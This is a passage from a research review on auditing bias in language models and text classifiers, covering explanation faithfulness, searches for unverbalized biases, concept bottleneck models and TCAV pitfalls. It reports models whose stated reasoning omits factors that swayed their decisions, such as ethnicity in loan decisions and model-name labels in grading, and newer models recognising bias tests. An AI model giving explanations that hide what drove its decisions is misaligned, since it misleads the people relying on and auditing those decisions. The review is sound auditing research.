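$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c' \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{C=c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the set of other values, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For gender in the nurse example, the divergence is $0.70 \ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 \ln(0.30/0.74) \approx 0.42$. Because the divergence is never negative, it shows that gender matters but not whom it helps.

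The second measure is the share of explanations that cite the concept as an influence, which is 0 for gender in this example. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures across all the concepts in a question.

To estimate the effects, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write edited versions that removed or swapped them. They collected 50 answers to each version. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, they also used a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size.

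The method was applied to 30 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias whose questions deliberately omit the information needed to answer them. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is who is "generally incompetent". In each table cell, the first value is the concept's effect and the second is the share of explanations that cite it.

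| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| The event | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the ambiguity of the question as its reason. Removing the men's wealth left the question just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o then frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of a social group had evidently made it more cautious, probably because of safety training. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent if he was rich, which goes against the usual stereotype. Its explanations hardly ever mentioned wealth either.

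The faithfulness scores can be misleading. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 although its explanations leave out a concept with a large effect. For Claude, all three effects round to 0.03, so its score depends on differences too small to show in the table. The separate figures for each concept are more informative than their correlation.

Over all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The 90% intervals overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking is uncertain. Matton and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid a social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid a safety measure. GPT-3.5 may therefore have had the more harmful omissions despite its higher score.

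### Attributing a response to words in the prompt

Changing one concept at a time can miss an influence when two concepts carry the same information. If a résumé contains both a first name and a pronoun, changing only the name may have little effect. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) proposes ConceptX, which changes many combinations of words. It keeps random subsets of a prompt's content words, replaces the others (for instance with neutral words), and measures how similar each new response is to a target, such as the original response. A word's importance is the average similarity when it is kept minus the average when it isn't.

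Amara and colleagues wrote 240 instructions that end with "You are a woman." or "You are a man." and tend to produce stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half of them, while TokenSHAP, a similar method for tokens, did so in fewer than 10%. Part of this advantage arises because ConceptX ignores words like "the" and so has fewer candidates to rank. ConceptX also treats each content word as a concept, so it is closer to token attribution than to a test of a concept that can be worded in many ways.

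In a separate test on film reviews, Amara and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini which word was most responsible for the sentiment. Deleting that word changed the sentiment more than deleting the word chosen by any attribution method. But a separate classifier measured the change, and the predictions to be explained came from two other models. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o mini recognises emotional words, but not whether it can report what influenced its own decision.

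### Searching for influences that go unstated

Matton and colleagues take the concepts from each question, but an auditor may want to know which of many possible concepts affect a model's decisions across a whole task. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for unverbalized biases, which are concepts that shift a model's decisions but are absent from its stated reasoning. The search needs only the model's responses, while the methods in the previous section look for concepts in the model's representations.

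The pipeline sorts the texts for a task into ten clusters and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 texts, without the tested model's responses, and proposes concepts that might affect a decision. It also writes one instruction for adding each concept and one for removing it. A smaller model follows these instructions to make two versions of each text, such as a résumé that lists fluent Spanish and one that doesn't. Another model checks whether the versions differ in anything else that could affect the decision.

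The tested model then responds to the original texts. If its reasoning cites a concept as a factor in more than 30% of these responses, the pipeline drops the concept, because the model already states it. For the remaining concepts, the tested model decides on both versions of each text.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the version with the concept succeeds, and $c$ the number in which only the version without it succeeds. A common form of the test statistic is

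$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

Suppose that 1,000 pairs give $b = 60$ and $c = 30$. The concept raises the acceptance rate by 3 percentage points, $\chi^2$ is 9.3, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. That would be good evidence from a single test, but the pipeline tests dozens of concepts on each model, and some would pass an ordinary 5% threshold by chance. The pipeline therefore divides 5% by the number of concepts (a Bonferroni correction). With 80 concepts, the threshold is about 0.06%, so this result fails, whereas $b = 65$ and $c = 25$ would pass.

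The pipeline starts with about 200 pairs and doubles the sample at each stage, stopping early if a test has clearly succeeded or has almost no chance of succeeding. It also checks the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. A concept counts as an unverbalized bias only if at most 30% of those responses cite it.

### Seven models and three tasks

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They found 52 unverbalized biases, with effects that ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. The table shows how many models had each bias and the range of its effects in percentage points.

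| Favoured version | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial, ethnic or religious minority | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Fluent English | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
| Formal tone | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |
| Fluent Spanish | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor described as Caucasian, citing possible fraud because his reported income of $156,564 was exceptionally high for a janitor. It approved the paired application, which described him as African American, and called the same income strong. Across 1,490 such pairs, the model approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often. Only 1.7% of the responses with changed decisions cited ethnicity.

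Earlier researchers already found the gender and race biases by hand, and o3 is instructed to pay special attention to protected attributes. The results on language and tone are therefore better evidence that the method can discover biases.

The effect sizes that Arcuschin and colleagues report tend to be too large, because a bias is more likely to pass their strict tests when chance inflates its estimate. They call the sizes lower bounds because the tests exclude borderline cases, but that exclusion makes the tests miss many small biases rather than underestimate the ones that pass. With 1,600 pairs and a threshold of 0.1%, the tests can reliably detect only effects of about 4.6 points or more, and many of the reported effects are smaller.

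About a third of the 52 biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, although they passed the stricter test. The two results may still be compatible, because the interval method treats the two versions as unrelated samples, which makes the intervals too wide for paired texts.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the pipeline on known biases, which they planted in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. They used 20 concepts, each in both directions, and told the model either to hide the bias or to state it openly. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and filtered out all 40 open ones. In the six misses, the checking model wrongly concluded that the reasoning had cited the concept. But the instructions for hidden biases told the model to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other, so the detection rate is little evidence of how well the pipeline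 finds biases of 3 points. Every condition also had a planted bias, so the test can't measure how often the pipeline raises false alarms.

### Edits that change more than the concept

The pipeline had 556 candidate concepts after removing duplicates. The check on the edits discarded 235 of them (42%) overall and 65% in hiring. For example, an edit meant to lower the prestige of a candidate's university replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a shorter degree from a community college. Edits meant to make a candidate look older added decades of experience, and none of the sampled pairs were acceptable.

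Removing these concepts was sensible, but the pipeline then can't report on them, so the lack of an age bias in its hiring results is not evidence that the models ignore age. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) note in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that a US judge ruled in June 2026 that the screening-software company Workday must face class-action claims, including discrimination against older workers.

Some edits that passed also seem confounded. In Arcuschin and colleagues' example for tone, the casual applicant wants money to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants a much-needed vacation with family. Gemma 3 27B rejected the first and approved the second, but the formal version also mentions family and gives a better reason for the trip. If many pairs differ like this, part of the 4.4-point effect isn't due to tone.

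Fluent Spanish has a similar problem, because some edits also added experience with translation or bilingual education. As a control, Arcuschin and colleagues gave four models 200 résumés each with fluent Spanish, French, German or Mandarin. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by −2.5 to 2.0 points. Mandarin's effect was 5.5 points on one model and at most 2.5 on the others. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the bias has an ethnic or cultural component, but none of these effects survived the full pipeline. The control also left out QwQ-32B, the only model in which the pipeline had found the bias.

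An auditor who uses model-written edits should read a sample of them for every concept that passes. Such edits did poorly in LIBERTy, but that is less worrying here because LIBERTy measures total effects, while this pipeline tries to hold everything except the edited concept constant.

### Unstated is not the same as unfair

Arcuschin and colleagues leave the user to judge whether a factor is fair. A bank has little reason to care about casual language in a loan application. Fluent English might matter for a job that involves writing, but penalising errors in a loan application could disadvantage immigrants. Either factor would be just as fair or unfair if the model had mentioned it.

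The pipeline deliberately leaves out factors that the model states, but these can also be unfair, so an auditor looking for discrimination would want to see them too. In hiring, fluent English raised acceptance by 21.5 points on the model tested in a follow-up, far more than any effect in the table. The pipeline filtered this factor out because 79% of the responses cited it. Grok 4.1 Fast had only three unverbalized biases, partly because it often discusses demographics openly. In university admissions, it inferred that an applicant was probably from a minority and counted this in her favour, although nobody had asked it to consider diversity.

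The definition also counts a concept as stated even if the reasoning dismisses it as "not a factor", so a model could deny that gender matters, change its decision when the gender changes, and still pass. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses a more helpful classification, which separates responses that admit a bias, mention a possible bias, don't mention it, or deny it.

### Evidence from inside the models

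Tests that edit the input can't show whether a model reacted to race itself or to something else that a name suggests, such as social class. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, therefore also intervened on the models' representations. In a simple setting, with résumés whose names signalled race and gender and prompts that told the models not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. But when Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, location and description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

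Asking for reasoning first removed the bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning never revealed the bias. Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender on 63 résumés, and none of its explanations mentioned this.

To intervene inside the models, they calculated a direction $u$ of length 1 for race and another for gender, using differences of means from a separate set of synthetic texts. They then changed each representation $v$ to

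$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along $u$. If texts about Black candidates average 3 along the race direction and texts about white candidates average −1, every representation moves to 1. Simply setting the value to 0, as in nullspace projection, had made the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

This edit reduced the bias to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below 1 point. In settings without bias, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. On a general knowledge test, three models lost at most about 1 point, and the smaller Gemma 3 model lost 3.7 points.

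The edit also worked when the résumé indicated race only indirectly. Models favoured candidates with ties to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory. These institutions may also differ in prestige, but removing directions learned from explicit signals of race eliminated most of the gap. This suggests that the models had inferred the candidates' race and used it, but doesn't prove it, because removing a direction can also disturb correlated properties, as Kumar and colleagues showed.

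The internal evidence comes from open models, because the edit requires access to their representations. Most of the evidence that explanations omit race and gender comes from commercial models such as Claude and GPT-4o. Nobody has therefore produced both kinds of evidence for the same commercial model.

### Which way the bias runs, and whether it persists

*Biases in the Blind Spot* reports 22 findings on gender and 21 on race or ethnicity in six of its seven models (all but Grok), and in each finding the model favoured women or minorities. The 43 findings are not independent, because the pipeline often tested the same bias through several similar concepts. The gender findings come from 12 combinations of model and task, and the race or ethnicity findings from 10. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

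Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of otherwise identical job candidates with typically Black or white names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.12 points. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Results for gender followed a similar pattern. The models answered without reasoning, so the study doesn't test what they would have cited in their explanations.

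Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but their older generation is a single model, GPT-3.5, whose results seem to depend on the test. It favoured men in their study. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that JobFair, an earlier benchmark with real résumés, found GPT-3.5 biased in every industry tested, and that the prevailing bias in the JobFair study was against men. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes another large experiment, in which models gave higher scores to female names but lower scores to names associated with Black men. Averaging scores separately by gender and by race could hide a penalty like this.

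Newer models have since superseded all those that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, and the demographic gaps may have shrunk. Gao and colleagues found no significant race or gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, and the interval ruled out an average gap of 3 points.

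This study used minimal prompts, though, and switched reasoning off where possible. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias until they added realistic details about a company. The newer models also recognise tests easily. When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equally every time, and 89% of their answers to an open question identified the task as a test of bias or fairness. That share fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality. Even in these less obvious tests, candidates gained as much from being listed first as any group gained from its names.

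Newer models' explanations can still omit factors that influenced their decisions. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade text responses that were all written by the same model but labeled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to responses labeled with the names of more capable models, and mostly did not disclose that the labels had affected the grades. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

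## Does routing a classifier through named concepts expose bias?

A language model can cite experience and skills while its decision depends on gender, because nothing ties the decision to the reasons it gives. A concept bottleneck model builds this tie into its design. One component, $f_C$, scores the text on named concepts, and a second component, $g$, predicts the label from those scores alone:

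$$\hat y = g\big(f_C(x)\big), \qquad f_C(x) = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$$

In the simplest version, $g$ multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds a constant to get the logit. Suppose a toxicity classifier has three concepts and a constant of −1.5, and its input is "Muslims are celebrating today":

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Threat | 0 | 5 | 0 |
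| Mentions a religious group | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

The logit is 0.2 + 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the comment gets a 62% probability of being toxic. An auditor can see from the weight of 2 that any mention of a religious group raises this probability. Setting the weight to zero lowers the logit to −1.3 and the probability to 21%, which changes the label. The auditor needs no concept vectors or counterfactual texts for this, provided that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

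### Where the concepts come from

Early bottleneck models needed people to label every concept in the training data. Most versions for text use language models for this instead. To build CB-LLM, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, 2024) asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each label, such as "overpriced" for negative Yelp reviews, and got 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. They scored each training text on each concept by how similar the text's vector was to the vector of the concept's name, then trained a layer to reproduce these scores.

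Before training this layer, they set a concept's score to zero in every text whose label didn't match the concept. This correction raised accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points but also changed what the scores mean. A positive review that calls a restaurant "pricey but worth it" now scores zero for "overpriced". The layer therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall".

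*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) presents CT-CBM, which starts from a fine-tuned classifier. A small language model lists the topics of each text, and the method merges similar topics into concepts. It adds concepts to the bottleneck, giving priority to those that influence the classifier and are easy to detect in its representations, until the bottleneck performs nearly as well as a version with an extra, unnamed channel. It then removes that channel. In the main experiments, 12 to 19 concepts were enough, while two competing methods used 41 to 78. A short list is easier to audit but may leave out rare concepts, as may the discovery methods described earlier.

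Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, built a bottleneck for hate speech and counter-speech. Its concepts are adjectives chosen with the help of social scientists, such as "derogatory" and "conciliatory". They asked a Llama model whether each adjective describes the text and used the probability of "yes" as the score. A small neural network then rescales the scores and predicts the label. The adjectives with the highest rescaled scores serve as the explanation, but unlike a single weight, a high score doesn't show whether the adjective counted for or against the label. For one comment labeled neutral, the top ten adjectives included "insulting" and "condescending".

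The table compares these bottlenecks with ordinary fine-tuned classifiers. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the separate labels.

| Bottleneck and task | Measure | Bottleneck | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM, film reviews | Accuracy | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| CB-LLM, Yelp reviews | Accuracy | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| CT-CBM, news topics | Accuracy | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| CT-CBM, medical abstracts | Accuracy | 56.7% | 62.7% |
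| Adjectives, offensive German posts | Macro-F1 | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| Adjectives, types of counter-speech | Macro-F1 | 0.630 | 0.746 |

The bottleneck reduces performance only slightly on the easier tasks, but more on medical abstracts and the seven types of counter-speech. The classifier that uses adjectives also outperforms every ordinary classifier on two other datasets.

### Removing an unwanted concept

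Sun and colleagues suggest that users could make predictions fairer by removing concepts. Their example is "overpriced", since people in different places judge prices differently. Removing it changed the prediction for 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews (79%) clearly described something as overpriced, so the concept mostly matched its name.

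The other 564 predictions also changed, although the separate model found no clear complaint about prices. Either that model missed some complaints or the concept's score responds to other things too. The mismatch is clearer in the film reviews, where the sentence with the highest score for "clever and unexpected humor" mocks a film that relies on knees in the crotch. "Overpriced" isn't a property of people, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing a concept reduces a social bias.

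Removing a concept may also have little effect if other concepts carry the same information. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues shuffled the scores of one adjective at a time across texts. This hardly affected performance, except for "insulting" in the German posts, where macro-F1 fell by 0.037. Their list contains near-synonyms such as "pejorative", "degrading" and "derogatory", so an auditor who removes one leaves the others in place.

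*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) proposes having an expert mark spurious concepts for removal, then retraining the model without them. If the training labels are biased, retraining can shift a removed concept's weight to other concepts that correlate with it.

### When a score carries more than its name

CT-CBM detected concepts well when it used labels from a competing method. With its own concepts, it reached an F1 score of only 0.52 for detecting them in news articles, yet it still got the topic right 91.1% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from leakage, which is information in the concept scores that is unrelated to the named concepts.

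Suppose the auditor in the opening example deletes "mentions a religious group" and retrains the model. The new insult score is 0.02 for harmless comments on most topics and 0.4 for harmless comments about Muslims. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model correctly finds no insult in any of these comments, so its concept detection looks perfect. But the logits differ:

$$4 \times 0.02 - 1.5 = -1.42 \qquad\qquad 4 \times 0.4 - 1.5 = 0.1$$

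The model now flags the comments about Muslims as toxic, even though its only concepts, "insult" and "threat", have reasonable weights. Training can make the concept scores depend on which group a comment mentions if comments about that group are more often labeled toxic, because this dependence helps predict the label.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that graded scores $\hat c$ add about the label $y$ when the yes-or-no values $c$ are already known:

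$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An auditor looking for bias can replace the label with the protected attribute. If half of the harmless comments in the example are about Muslims, the yes-or-no values leave one bit of uncertainty about whether a comment is one of them. The graded scores leave none, so the leakage is one bit, the most possible here.

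Another test, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), trains two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from the model's concept scores and the other from the true concept values. If the first predicts better, the scores leak. The same paper notes that even accurate concepts can leak, and that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce the model's performance. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the label from leakage about other concepts. The insult score in the example has both kinds, because it reveals the deleted concept and so helps predict the label.

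The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had no relation to the label. A model with graded scores still reached high accuracy, which could only come from leakage. Rounding the scores reduced accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. In the toxicity example, rounding gives both kinds of comment a logit of −1.5. But rounding also discards the difference between a mild insult and a severe one.

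Other remedies act during training. Bhan and colleagues use the extra channel in CT-CBM partly because it can absorb information that would otherwise end up in the concept scores. They evaluated it by accuracy, concept detection and number of concepts, none of which measures leakage directly. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for leakage to the training objective and a more flexible final step to improve concept detection. It reports the best trade-off between accuracy, concept detection and leakage, though a flexible final step is harder to read than a list of weights.

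None of these remedies helps if the first component gets the concept wrong for one group. If it gives "Muslims are celebrating today" an insult score of 0.9, rounding turns this into a definite insult. Inspecting the weights won't reveal the error, because the bias lies in the network that produces the scores. An auditor should swap the groups in a text and check both the concept scores and the final label for changes.

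The adjective scores show how such errors can arise. One comment insulted another user's intelligence, but its most relevant adjectives included "sexist" and "gender discriminatory". Labadie-Tamayo et al. explain that these describe the previous comment, which contained a crude sexual remark and was included in the prompt as context. In their user study, 15 colleagues judged 42% of the adjectives in the explanations relevant and 28% irrelevant.

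### Direct tests of bias

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, tested a toxicity classifier with a concept bottleneck for bias. They trained it on Civil Comments without predefined concepts, then used language models to name the concepts it learned. Its F1 score for toxicity was 0.708, against 0.716 for an ordinary classifier also built on ModernBERT. Swapping identity terms changed its logit by 0.448 on average, and they conclude that a bottleneck does not automatically reduce bias. They don't give this figure for the ordinary classifier, so it's unclear whether the bottleneck affected bias.

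They then trained a small set of factors that scale each concept's contribution, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the average shift to 0.236 and the F1 score to 0.698. The model became better at ranking harmless comments about a group below toxic comments that mention no group (the AUC rose from 0.905 to 0.934). But it became worse at ranking toxic comments about a group above harmless comments that mention none (the AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.951). The repair therefore reduced false alarms but made abuse against these groups easier to miss. The training did not use the concepts' names, so the repair did not depend on anyone understanding them.

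Experts can instead choose the concepts so that group membership is not among them. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested this on 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy. To simulate biased evaluators, they added an average of $b$ points to men's scores, which range from 4 to 20, and subtracted the same from women's. They then trained models on these scores and compared the predictions for male and female versions of each application, which differed in names, pronouns and similar cues. The expected gap in favour of men is

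$$\text{gap} = \text{gap}_0 + 2b\,\Delta$$

where $\text{gap}_0$ is the gap without the added bias, and $\Delta$ is how much more likely the male version seems to come from a man, judging by the model's representation. For ordinary text embeddings, $\text{gap}_0$ was −0.67 and $\Delta$ was 0.912. An added bias of one point therefore produces a gap of about 1.15 points in favour of men.

The alternative was to have language models score each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff consider important, such as course grades and the strength of recommendation letters. With these scores, the gap was close to zero however large the added bias. When $b$ was 2.5, the model with ordinary embeddings put almost no women in the top 20% of applicants, but the share of women stayed stable when the model used the criteria scores. Removing gendered cues from the applications was less effective,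 because gender could still be predicted from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.812.

This is the best evidence here that named concepts can reduce bias, but comparing male and female versions only detects the influence of the cues that were swapped. The criteria include university subjects and work history, which can correlate with gender. Isley and colleagues also warn that biased evaluations can distort the weights of legitimate criteria. For example, if women do more public service and evaluators mark women down, the model may learn to give public service too little weight. This can happen even when the public service score is accurate, so it isn't leakage. An auditor would see the low weight but couldn't tell from the model alone whether it reflects the program's priorities or the evaluators' bias.

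### Explaining a classifier already in use

The weights of a bottleneck model describe only that model. A company can't learn what its ordinary RoBERTa classifier relies on by training a bottleneck model on the same data, even if the two are equally accurate. CB-LLM misclassified about 5.9% of the film reviews, and the ordinary RoBERTa classifier about 5.4%. If they made no errors in common, they disagreed on 11.3% of the reviews. In a toxicity task, that much disagreement could include most of the comments about a small group.

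Ranjbar and colleagues keep an existing classifier's representations and replace only its final step with a concept bottleneck, creating a closer substitute for the original. On a task with 28 emotion labels, this substitute's macro-F1 was 0.509, compared with 0.523 for an ordinary classifier and 0.459 for a bottleneck trained together with the rest of the model. But the new final step, like a probe, may use information that the original step did not use.

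An auditor could train the new final step to reproduce the original classifier's scores instead of the correct labels, and then check how often the two agree on texts about each group. Even close agreement would not prove that they rely on the same concepts, because two models can give the same answers using different concepts that usually occur together. The auditor can use the bottleneck to choose which concepts to test, but still has to run the original classifier on texts in which only those concepts change.

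## When does a concept explanation mislead?

An auditor can apply a method correctly and still get a misleading explanation. The examples used to define a concept may represent something else, or testing a different layer of the same classifier may give the opposite result. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from image classifiers. The arithmetic behind the problems is the same for text classifiers, but their severity may differ.

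### Examples that bring in other attributes

A photograph of a man also shows his clothes, his skin colour and the room he is in. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, therefore call a set of concept images a "bag of concepts". For their gender concepts, they downloaded 100 images each of men and women, most of whom were white. These concepts got higher scores for volleyball players but not for basketball players, and they think the concept vectors measured race along with gender. A set of biographies used to define a gender concept has the same problem if most of the women in it are nurses.

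They also tested whether TCAV scores reflect the size of a bias. They trained five classifiers to distinguish doctors from nurses, varying the share of men among the doctors and matching it with the same share of women among the nurses. The table compares the difference in accuracy between men and women with the difference between the TCAV scores for "man" and "woman". Both differences are in percentage points, averaged over the two occupations.

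| Men among the doctors in training | Accuracy gap | TCAV gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 44.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 32.5 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 34.5 |

The TCAV gap identifies the balanced classifier but is nearly useless for ranking the others. With 75% men, it was larger than with no men, although the accuracy gap was only a seventh as large. This may be partly because the original TCAV score ignores how strongly a concept influences predictions. The accuracy gap is also an imperfect measure, because gender can influence every decision a classifier makes but rarely change the label.

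The individual scores look odd, too. Tong and Kagal used women as the negative examples for "man" and vice versa. The two vectors should therefore point in nearly opposite directions, and their scores for one occupation should add up to about 100%. For doctors, the balanced classifier's scores were 89% and 82%. The paper doesn't explain this, so the set-up may have differed from the description.

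### One concept, two datasets

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2022) compares two sets of vectors for 32 visual concepts in the same scene classifier, one built from the ADE20k image collection and the other from Pascal. Both sets detected their concepts reasonably well, with an average AUC above 0.85. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

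A likely cause is that the collections contain different objects. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and in 0.5% of ADE20k's. In a simpler explanation that gives each labeled concept a weight, "dog" was among the top concepts for recognising a corn field when the explanation used Pascal, but not when it used ADE20k.

Two concept vectors with low similarity can still give similar TCAV scores. For example, if the gradient of the logit is (1, 1), the derivative is 1 along both (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though these vectors are at a right angle. An auditor therefore has to compare the scores as well as the vectors.

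Similar evidence comes from text. The F1 score of the gender vectors that Schröder and colleagues tested fell by half when the vectors came from another dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activate one neuron in BERT. In one dataset the neuron appeared to respond to song titles, but the pattern didn't hold in other datasets. They recommend using several datasets because any one dataset covers only a narrow part of English.

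Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing concept examples that resemble the classifier's training data. For text, this advice conflicts with using templates, so a finding that holds for both templates and real comments would be much more convincing than one that holds for only one of them.

They also argue that concepts should be easy to learn. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub", all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A classifier seems unlikely to identify a bathroom by first identifying things it recognises less reliably. However, they measured how hard each concept was to learn using features from a separate pretrained network, so the result is only indirect evidence about the classifier they were explaining.

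### Layers that disagree

To test concept vectors against known answers, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, generated images of simple coloured shapes. In one network, the concept "cross" counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, although both layers encoded shape well. They measure agreement between layers as

$$\text{consistency} = |2p - 1|$$

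where $p$ is the share of layers at which the concept's TCAV score is higher than that of random concepts. If this is true of three layers out of four, the consistency is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet. But 23% of the values for the artificial images and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, and an auditor who tests only one layer can't know whether a result is among them.

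This disagreement between layers comes partly from how networks process numbers. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers. Adding 1 to an input of 2 then raises the output by 1, while adding 1 to an input of −3 changes nothing, so no fixed step in the later layer can match the earlier step for every input. Nicolson and colleagues prove a general version of this and suspect that each layer represents a different component of the concept.

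There don't seem to be comparable figures for text classifiers. The studies of abuse detectors used the representation that feeds the classification head, so their results don't cover earlier layers. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. *GCAV* (2025) instead merges the vectors from different layers of an image classifier into one, which makes the scores more consistent but doesn't show which layer's score was right.

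### Entangled concepts

In another experiment, Nicolson and colleagues changed the training images so that only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" depends on texture and shape, not colour, yet "red" now got a high TCAV score for that class. They conclude that the score was misleading, because the vector for "red" had become similar to the one for "triangle". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, and they take this as evidence that it didn't use colour.

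That evidence is weaker than it looks because every red shape in these images was a triangle. A network could therefore use red as an extra sign of a triangle without ever making a mistake. Testing the network on a red striped square would settle the question. If it labels the square a striped triangle, the high score for "red" was correct. An auditor has the same problem with biographies in which most nurses are women, and needs texts about male nurses to resolve it.

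The negative examples also affect what a concept vector represents. Nicolson and colleagues built vectors for medical features in a skin-cancer classifier, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random images as negatives, the vectors detected the features with only 50–65% accuracy. Using images that lacked the feature raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the vectors for opposite features often became the most similar to each other, probably because they shared the same negatives. Nicolson and colleagues trust neither set of vectors, yet many of the TCAV scores were consistent across layers and medically plausible. An auditor who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to doubt them.

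### Scores close to neutral

Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the same analysis can give a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. More data doesn't always help. Suppose that the true derivative for a text is $\mu$, and that its estimate from $N$ examples varies around $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of a positive estimate is

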